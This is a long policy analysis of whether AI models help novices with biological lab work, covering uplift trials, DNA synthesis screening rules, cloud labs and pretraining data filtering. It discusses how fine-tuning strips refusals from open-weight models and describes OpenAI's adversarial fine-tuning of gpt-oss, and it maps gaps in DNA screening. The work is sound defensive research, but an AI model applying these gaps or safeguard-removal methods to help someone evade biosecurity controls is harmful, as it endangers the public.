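### Did the participants lack skill or good advice?

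That study came in November 2026, when researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on core task B, the only one in which the AI group did worse. Before the bench work, participants had to choose materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

In the original count, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished, so poor lab technique seemed to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. They reclassified everyone by what they used in their last attempt.

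| Stage of core task B | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

In the table, more people dropped out before the hands-on stage than during it. The models contributed to this by often giving wrong advice about the choices made before that stage. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and they handle badly written questions much better. A new trial could therefore find a larger uplift even if its participants were no more skilled.

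Among the 29 people with a workable plan, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate "could be as high as" this, and they are right to be cautious. Although people were assigned to the AI group at random, the 29 were not a random sample of that group. They had found a workable plan despite frequent bad advice, and people who can do that are probably also more careful at the bench. The other 48 might have done worse with the same plan.

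The 41% could also be too low. Someone who found a workable plan in the last week had little time to practise it, and wrong advice about the bench work may have caused some of the 17 failures. With only 29 people, the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 59% even if they had been a random sample. Judging whether AI helped with the hands-on work would also require the same count for the internet group, in which slightly more people completed the task.

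A rough calculation shows how much the advice might matter. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed core task B. That is 32% of the AI group, twice the actual share, though most of the group would still have failed. The estimate is probably optimistic because of the selection, and it covers only one of the three tasks.

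For someone designing defences, the cause of the failures matters more than their number. Some failures come from a lack of manual skill, which takes practice whatever model a person has. Others come from bad advice, which disappears when a better model comes out, and open-weight models reach the same level some months later. The low completion rate in 2025 reflected both causes, so it is not a lasting measure of how hard the work is.

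### Why do people do so much better on a screen?

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested novices at about the same time and with some of the same models, but entirely on computers. The participants worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had scores from experts without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

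The multiple of 4.16 is measured from a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even the novices with AI got most of the problems wrong. The ratio of those percentages is 3.4, and rounding cannot account for the whole difference from 4.16. The published figure may be a ratio of odds, or may adjust for differences between the problems. The comparison with experts is also somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

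The sample was 57 people. Ten of them, none from a scientific or technical background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the public questions online. These problems make the exact size of the uplift uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of a fourfold difference.

The multiples of 4.16 on a screen and 1.4 in the laboratory measure different things and start from very different rates, so they don't show that AI helps three times as much on a screen. If 55% of people complete a task without AI, as in core task A, even perfect help can multiply the rate by only 1.8, whereas a 5% rate of correct answers could rise twentyfold. Some of the gap between the studies comes from this arithmetic and would remain if AI were equally useful in both settings.

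There is also a real difference, which the age of the models cannot explain. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions make the models look better than they are because experts write the questions in precise terms and include the relevant facts. A beginner who gets an unexpected result in the lab may not know which details matter. The participants also made limited use of what the models could do, and four in ten never uploaded a photograph. But those who used the models more did no better at core task A.

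Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos are a good way to learn manual techniques, and the internet group could watch them too. In that respect, the internet was a much stronger alternative to AI for lab work than for written problems. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

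The user's skill also limits results on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often beat the novices using them. Some participants presumably asked poor questions or rejected good answers in favour of their own. A model can therefore score higher on a benchmark than a beginner does with its help, even on these tasks.

The failures in core task B support the same conclusion, since many came from choices people made on a computer. The contrast is therefore partly between computer work and physical work, and partly between a well-defined question with one marked answer and a long project in which the user has to work out what to ask.

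Recent tests of models working alone on realistic laboratory problems support this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of five agents, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. Unlike an experienced scientist, a beginner usually cannot supply such a hint, which may be one reason the same model helps trained people more.

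OpenAI has also noticed the weakness of older benchmarks, which it says use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of daily work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which professional scientists used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

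### What would a trial with 2026 models need?

Neither the Active Site trial nor the one at Los Alamos used a model from 2026. Repeating the larger trial with newer models would be useful, but it still wouldn't separate the effect of good advice from that of manual skill. The organisers could do this by adding a third group that receives a correct, checked plan for a harmless task at the start. If participants were assigned to this group at random, its success rate would be an unbiased estimate of what beginners can do at the bench, unlike the figure of 12 out of 29. If people with a 2026 model did as well as people with the checked plan, wrong planning advice would no longer be holding them back.

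A fourth group could use the models of mid-2025. Without it, nobody could tell whether a better result came from better models or from the public's longer experience with AI. One of the trial's authors writes in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. At least one group should use the best open-weight model, to test what people can do with a model they can download.

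The trial would also need more people or easier tasks. If 6.6% of people complete the core workflow without AI, a standard calculation shows that researchers would need roughly 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Active Site had about 76 in each group. With easier tasks, more people would finish, so a trial of the same size would have more statistical power. But if the tasks are too easy, the internet group will do nearly as well as anyone can, as in core task A.

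Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that looking for statistical significance is a mistake because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They want researchers to record in detail how AI helps or misleads each person, and they recommend splitting the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing the previous one. Gupta and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and want researchers to decide in advance what result would count as material uplift. Detailed records were useful in the reanalysis of core task B, because the totals alone had suggested the wrong obstacle. But such records don't show whether the people with AI would have succeeded without it. A trial of several hundred people with independent segments could both produce detailed records and measure uplift.

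Participants should have more practice with the models than the four hours of general training in 2025, and more time for the work itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, lists short duration as a common limitation of uplift studies, since the skills people can learn with AI in a few days may not predict what they can learn over a longer period. A determined person has more than eight weeks and can learn better ways of using the models from others.

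In other respects the 2025 trial was easier than a real project. The participants had a working laboratory and a full stock of materials, and they did each task separately rather than as part of one continuous project. A new trial could at least connect the tasks, using harmless stand-ins throughout. The essay for METR acknowledges that a team of experts working on something new would be much harder to study than beginners following known methods, but it calls for pilot studies of such teams to begin now.

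The essay argues that skilled organisers for large trials are scarcer than funds. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, within the estimated range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million for building well-known biology benchmarks, but it also took four people more than a year of concentrated work. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The essay proposes large trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that companies run on each new model.

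That schedule works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. Researchers would have to test the open-weight model before it is released, or test a closed model of similar ability early enough to warn everyone else. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared about six months later, in February 2026. Many estimates put open-weight models about that far behind closed ones.

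## Can controls on laboratory materials and equipment hold?

The beginners in Active Site's trial had a working, fully stocked laboratory. Anyone without one must first obtain equipment and materials, which a downloaded model cannot supply. Each purchase lets a seller ask who the buyer is and what the item is for, but the answers reveal much more for some items than for others.

### Why equipment is hard to control

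Universities, hospitals, food companies and schools use much of the same basic laboratory equipment. A seller can learn almost nothing about a buyer's purpose from an order for pipettes, and checking every such order would burden many honest customers to catch a rare dishonest one. Many companies make this equipment, and old machines often work well enough. Basic equipment therefore fails three of the five tests for a chokepoint: it has easy substitutes, it passes through many hands, and restricting it would burden legitimate users more than they would accept.

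Resale makes control harder still, because a seller can check the first buyer but can't control who buys the equipment next. *Public Health Preparedness*, a 2026 report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO, examined the security risks of how federal agencies dispose of laboratory equipment. Between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, agencies sold export-controlled equipment to apparent resellers, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*. The committee warned that terrorists or hostile states could have acquired it. If government agencies sell sensitive equipment this way, private laboratories are unlikely to be more careful with theirs.

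Controls probably work better on specialised equipment that has few makers and few civilian users. Such equipment matters most to large programmes, so restricting it does less to hinder a small group with modest aims.

### Why made-to-order DNA is easier to watch

Biologists rarely make long pieces of DNA themselves. They send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Like any seller, the company can learn who the customer is, but it also learns exactly which DNA sequence the customer wants.

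*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a roadmap published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that this makes DNA the best chokepoint in biology. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects. With outside researchers, they compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention and found none as promising, for three reasons. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. The order itself can reveal a dangerous purpose. And gene-length DNA is difficult to make well, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell it.

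The first reason applies only to engineered pathogens. Someone who already has a natural sample may not need synthetic DNA, so the roadmap treats live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes a similar criticism of the new American policy, which concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves other sources of dangerous organisms to other rules.

The number of companies may not stay small either. The genetic material for a well-known experiment in 2002 cost $300,000, and IFP estimates it would now cost less than $1,000. Falling prices usually mean more people can make a product, and they leave each supplier less money for checks.

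### What a supplier checks

Synthesis screening combines several checks and duties:

- **The order.** Software compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a trained person usually looks at the order.
- **The customer.** The supplier confirms the customer's identity and looks for a legitimate reason to want the material. This can involve the customer's employer, publications and any sanctions.
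- **Records.** The supplier keeps details of the order and the customer, so that investigators can trace the material later.
- **Reports.** If the supplier cannot resolve a concern, it tells the authorities.

A supplier can still fill an order when the screening software finds a match. For example, a university group working on a vaccine may need part of a dangerous pathogen's DNA, and the supplier can send it after confirming that the group exists and has permission for the work. Checking the customer therefore matters as much as the software, and it takes more of the staff's time.

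Suppliers also need to know which sequences should cause concern. If their database is too broad, they delay harmless research, and if it is too narrow, they miss dangerous sequences. According to IFP, no government had issued a sufficiently detailed standard by June 2026, although industry had asked for one for nearly two decades. A voluntary consortium of suppliers, scientists and policymakers has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and regulators could adopt its work.

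### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

Some companies began screening orders in the early 2000s, though no law required it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a *Guardian* reporter tested the industry in 2006 by ordering a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome, chosen to pose as little hazard as possible, which was delivered to a house in London. That December, a US advisory board recommended common screening standards and suggested that the government tie research funding to the use of compliant suppliers.

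Cost was a problem from the start. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. The automatic check would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the plan within months after others in the field criticised it. That November five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

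The advisory board's suggestion about funding took more than 17 years to become policy. In April 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. But suppliers could simply declare that they complied, and IFP reports that independent tests later found that some had overstated their compliance.

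The framework's first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took eighteen months to do so.

### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes the policy's main duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". A benchtop synthesizer is a machine that makes DNA or RNA in a customer's own laboratory. The government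 is phasing in the policy, which will take full effect in October 2027.

Certification replaces the supplier's own declaration. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the screening standards and decide which sequences are of concern. It will also verify the organisations that screen orders (screeners) and test how well screeners and suppliers perform. A supplier must send every order above a minimum length to a verified screener, check its customers and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the health department will publish the list of certified suppliers.

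Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report the concerns they cannot resolve. An investigator with reports from several companies might see a pattern that no single company could.

The rule for benchtop synthesizers is stricter than the 2024 version, which covered only their sale. A new machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. In effect, the manufacturer keeps some control over a machine after selling it, which a developer cannot do with model weights after publishing them.

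Penalties apply mainly to the buyers. The policy links compliance to the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

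### Buyers without federal money

The policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* quotes an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

That percentage may understate the problem. Federally funded researchers usually work in institutions that already have safety committees and a reputation to protect. Most people who might want to cause harm have no grant to lose, so the policy protects against them only if suppliers apply the same checks to every customer.

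Suppliers that serve both universities and private customers may well screen all orders, because running two systems is awkward and they need certification for their university business. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang 王方, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. But NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy's preamble says responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

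Only Congress can readily extend the screening duty to the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require the private sector to screen. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

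Neither bill was law on 12 November 2026, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them. It wants a single act that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year. NTI aims for the act to pass early in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the text.

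Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise. AI companies give up little by supporting it, since the duty would fall on another industry. The signatures of American DNA manufacturers are stronger evidence of support, because they would have to do the screening, although they would also benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on their cheaper competitors.

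A law would also last longer than NSTM-6, which a later president can change without Congress. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation can favour large companies with staff to handle it. They suggest that clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services would let small suppliers buy screening at a reasonable price.

### Screening outside the United States

| Place | Measure | Who it covers | Status |
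|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Issued November 2026, full force in October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance | Suppliers and users, voluntarily | Published October 2024 |
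| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including private ones | Introduced but stalled |

The information on the EU and New Zealand comes from Mehta and Hopkins, who wrote in spring 2026. The EU proposal goes further than NSTM-6 because it regulates the sale itself, whoever is buying. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its more controversial provisions on genetically modified organisms.

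*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the British science ministry (DSIT), covers benchtop equipment as well as orders by post. It has no penalty comparable to the loss of American funding. IFP says Britain has since made mandatory screening a priority.

China has about a third of the companies that sell gene-length DNA, more than any other country, but Mehta and Hopkins found no national screening policy there. China's largest suppliers belong to the IGSC and say they screen to its standards. American rules have some effect abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP spoke to a German company that had started using a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for US grants.

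Mehta and Hopkins put US buyers' share of the world market at 30 to 40%. They think a law covering all US sales could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since suppliers would probably not keep a separate system for other countries. The funding rule alone covers a smaller share.

### What happens to machines already sold?

NSTM-6 applies to new benchtop synthesizers. Gronvall worries about the machines already in laboratories, which their owners can keep using and perhaps resell. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require either.

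IFP replies that few such machines are in use and that manufacturers can build controls into new ones far more easily than they can change thousands of old ones. It also says that cryptography now makes screening possible on machines without a network connection. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't deal with the existing machines. A government could register them or pay to replace them while there are still few.

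The problem has also had little attention. In June 2026, Sentinel Bio knew of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, and it was still looking in November.

### How much screening is enough?

The roadmap sets four targets for 2030:

1. More than 80% of the companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
2. Public information leaves a malicious buyer unable to tell easily which companies would let an order through.
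3. Legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble.
4. In realistic tests, 90% of companies correctly identify dangerous sequences.

Current screening is probably far from the first target. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Their count is larger than IFP's 200 because IFP counts only companies that sell gene-length DNA. Some suppliers screen without advertising it, so the true share is higher.

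Laws in a few places could change this quickly. The United States has 25% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, China 33% and the EU 11%. If all three made screening compulsory and every supplier there complied, 69% of these suppliers would be covered. To reach 80%, more than a third of the suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen.

IFP argues that screening is useful even if one careless company lets dangerous orders through, because it also deters people from ordering and helps the police find those who do. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected.

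The comparison with LoJack is limited because a car thief steals repeatedly and will eventually take a car with a transmitter, whereas someone planning an attack may need only one delivery. IFP's own simulation of screening also differs from the LoJack case, since coverage of 10 or 20% achieved almost nothing and the benefit grew quickly only above 50 or 60%.

A simpler model, in which all the figures are invented, shows why. Suppose a malicious buyer picks suppliers at random and keeps trying until the material arrives or the police step in. Suppose also that suppliers that screen orders recognise 90% of the dangerous ones. The table gives the chance that the police stop the buyer in time.

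| Suppliers that screen | Police act on 20% of caught orders | Police act on 50% | Police act on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 14% | 29% | 40% |
| 80% | 34% | 56% | 67% |
| 100% | 64% | 82% | 88% |

If the police act on half of the caught orders, raising coverage from 20% to 50% adds 19 percentage points to the chance of stopping the buyer, and raising it from 50% to 80% adds 27. At 80% coverage, what the police do matters about as much as what suppliers do. The chance of stopping the buyer nearly doubles if the police act on four in five caught orders instead of one in five, because a refusal that nobody follows up only delays the buyer.

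The model understates the benefit of screening because it leaves out people who never order for fear of being caught, but it still gives a sense of scale. In the first section's invented example, a control cancelled most of what AI had added by making materials ten times harder to get. With 80% coverage and action on half the orders it catches, screening cuts the chance of getting the material by a factor of only 2.3. With full coverage and action on 80% of caught orders, the factor would be about eight.

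Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in the Sentinel Bio update *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, take a similar view of follow-up. They want better ways to report signs of misuse to law enforcement, which they consider an increasingly crucial complement to refusing orders. They also admit that technical advances since the spring have required changes to their screening strategy, and that screening may one day be less robust than they had hoped. If so, they would give it lower priority, although they have promoted it for years.

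The second target, uncertainty about who screens, partly conflicts with the American policy. Federally funded buyers need a public list of certified suppliers to know where they may buy, but IFP argues against publishing such lists. A law covering every supplier in a country would ease the conflict, because buyers would have to assume that any supplier might screen. The same uncertainty makes progress towards the 80% target hard to measure, though independent auditors could test suppliers in confidence and publish only the overall figure.

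### Who pays?

Checking an order is cheap because free software exists, and IFP says suppliers can no longer credibly claim that it costs too much. Checking the customer has cost more because it took staff time. One study cited in the roadmap put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at equal or better accuracy.

A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210. Manually checking a new customer who places a single order would add 7 to 20% to that price, and an AI-assisted check would add less than 2%. A researcher who buys from three companies currently goes through three checks. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a shared credential, which researchers would get by proving their legitimacy once and could then use with both DNA suppliers and AI services.

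These figures leave out the work inside universities. Esvelt expects NSTM-6 to create much more work for biosafety officers, who will have to explain the rules and monitor purchases. Because one researcher's mistake can threaten a whole institution's funding, some universities will probably add checks that the policy doesn't require. Even so, Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

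Endy is less sure that NIST will have the money. The agency has a lot to do quickly, and the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". A delay at NIST would hold up everything else, because suppliers cannot qualify until NIST has verified a screener, and researchers need qualified suppliers. The government would then have to postpone the purchasing rule or leave researchers with very few places to buy. It could reduce this risk by funding verification before less urgent parts of the programme.

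These costs have to be weighed against the chance of preventing a disaster. In an analysis cited by IFP, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million.

The cost is much easier to estimate than the benefit, which depends on how often somebody would otherwise use synthetic DNA to cause a pandemic. There is no known case of anyone building a biological weapon with synthetic DNA, so estimates of that frequency cannot be checked against past cases. But a pandemic would do so much damage that even a small reduction in its probability could justify spending £60 million a year.

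### Remote and automated laboratories

Most beginners lack equipment and practical skill, but they can pay someone else to do an experiment. Contract research organisations have long offered this service, using their own scientists. In a cloud laboratory, the customer sends instructions over the internet and machines carry out much of the work.

The Active Site trial gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In core task B, 29 of the 77 people with AI had a workable plan and 12 succeeded. If a machine had done the hands-on work without error, at most 29 would have succeeded, or 38% instead of 16%, because it would have carried out the other plans as written, including their mistakes.

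Newer models give better planning advice, so an automated laboratory would probably help a beginner more today than it would have in 2025. The models' judgement is still a weak point, as the LabBench results showed. Automation considerably reduces a beginner's need for manual skill, but it reduces the need for judgement only as far as the models improve.

A laboratory that sells its services can also refuse customers. It often sees the procedure, the materials and the results, whereas a DNA supplier sees one order. Staff at a contract research organisation may notice that a request makes no sense for the company that sent it. A highly automated laboratory has fewer people watching, so it would need software to flag unusual work for a human to review.

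A laboratory that runs experiments for clients has to check those clients itself, because the company that sells it DNA deals only with the laboratory. IFP names contract research organisations and cloud laboratories among the next chokepoints to secure. In November 2026 Sentinel Bio announced a programme on both, which will also cover some physical materials, including live pathogens. This work is much less advanced than DNA screening, which has had two decades to develop standards and still has no law covering the whole American market.

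Client checks would also have drawbacks for drug companies, which use outside laboratories for confidential projects and would not want the details in a shared database. Laboratories could keep most of the information themselves and pass on only unresolved concerns, much as DNA suppliers do under NSTM-6.

Remote laboratories also fail the first test for a chokepoint, because people who have their own laboratory and the skill to use it don't need a remote one. Checks on clients would mainly stop people who lack a laboratory or the skill to use it, who are also the people a good model helps most.

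Those checks also depend on automation remaining a service. A company that runs the machines can turn a client away, but a company that sells them usually cannot see how they are used, just like a developer that has published a model's weights. If automated systems become cheap enough for small laboratories to own, their makers could build in the kind of authorisation that new benchtop synthesizers will need. They would have to do so before the first large sales, because machines already sold would be as hard to control as old synthesizers are now.

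## Does scarce training data limit what a downloaded model can do?

People can use a downloaded model without the data it was trained on. But if they want it to do something it does badly, they need suitable examples to train it further.

A language model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights with far fewer examples and works best at changing how the model uses that knowledge. It removes refusals easily because the model already has the knowledge needed to answer. Teaching a model a subject that was missing from its pretraining takes much more material, which may be hard to get.

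Some of the knowledge a model would need is tacit and has not been written down. Companies and governments keep other material secret. In biology, much of the useful data comes from experiments that somebody has to pay for. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* points out that living systems and experimental methods vary, so people also have to label and check the results before a model can learn much from them. Policy can do little about unwritten knowledge or the price of an experiment, but it can affect who gets the results.

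### Models that never learned the subject

A developer can also make training data scarce on purpose by leaving a subject out of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, an automatic filter first removed documents that seemed to concern hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

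O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous work. When the models judged each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models also scored below the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, which are a poorer test of knowledge because a model can often guess from the wording. In the original set of four-way questions, always picking the longest answer was correct 46% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects among the filtered models.

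The researchers then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, about 0.05% of the amount used in the original training. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually stop working within a few hundred steps (adjustments of the weights) of such training. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. UK AISI, which took part in the study, considers the choice of training data one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models, along with audits in which testers have full access to the model.

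These models were small; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. They were also weaker than other open models of the same size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the standard test correctly. A filter also cannot remove information that a user supplies. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find such a passage gains little from the model. This is only partly convincing, because a model can explain a scientific paper that a beginner has found but doesn't understand.

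Filtering also works only for abilities that depend on specialised facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does little against behaviour such as writing abusive text, which needs no rare knowledge. By the same reasoning, it would hardly affect fraud, because a convincing letter takes only ordinary writing skill. Hacking is probably in between, because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming.

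In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removing a subject from the training data handicapped larger models more than smaller ones, even though larger models might be expected to work out more of it from everything else they learn. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Removing individual words and phrases left the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead produced a much smaller gap, about thirtyfold. The trend is encouraging, but it may not hold for models with trillions of weights.

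How long such a safeguard lasts depends mainly on how hard it is to get suitable training data, because computing costs little at this scale. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one run of the further training in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data "may become a key bottleneck". The harmless material and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that suitable training data could take a lot of expert help and cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is hundreds of times the estimated cost of the computing.

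If the first person to bear that expense published the data, or a model trained on it, nobody else would have to pay. Filtering by one developer also achieves little while another open-weight model of similar ability has the knowledge that was filtered out. Filtering would protect people much better if all the leading open developers did it.

### How dangerous could OpenAI make its own model?

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The company wanted to estimate the most that a skilled attacker could achieve with a computing budget of millions of dollars but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

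In OpenAI's own tests, the altered model performed worse on average than o3, a closed model that the company had already placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology tests run with SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3. It improved substantially in biology but hardly at all in hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that it might add a little to what existing open-weight models could do in biology, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

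The study offers some evidence that data is scarce. Wallace and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated the danger because their training data was small and incomplete, and because experts have to select such data carefully. If OpenAI found good examples hard to collect, a small group would presumably find it even harder.

However, another result suggests that scarce data may not limit a model much. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance* if half of the writing on a subject mostly repeats the other half, because a developer would then have to remove nearly all of it to make a difference. But the comparison is weak evidence, since the two OpenAI models probably differed in other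 ways too.

The favourable result applies to gpt-oss as it was in August 2025. Today's open-weight models start out much more capable, and a developer would have to repeat the exercise for each new one.

### Biological models depend more on experiments

General language models learn biology mainly from text. Specialised biological models learn from DNA and protein sequences, and sometimes from laboratory measurements, to predict things like a protein's shape or a mutation's effect. Most are far smaller than leading language models, and their developers usually publish the weights. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that these models are the concern, rather than ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The specialised models are probably most useful to trained people, who can test the predictions in a laboratory.

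Some developers already leave data on viruses out of their models' training. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, but not on viruses that can infect human cells. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on such models, this made Evo 2 worse at predictions about those viruses.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect more closely by training protein models of five sizes with and without viral data. Leaving the data out weakened predictions about viral proteins but barely affected predictions about other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved only 36% as much without viral data as with it. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

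Training the models on the missing data almost completely removed the weakness, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Filtering therefore protects only against people who cannot get the data, and most data of this kind is already public. Maiwald and colleagues think withholding data that is not yet public might still have a lasting effect, because their models needed examples from a group of viruses to become good at predicting its proteins and could not readily work them out from other groups. The evidence comes from one design of model, with a single training run for each version, and one family of viruses accounted for most of the weakness. The tests also measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

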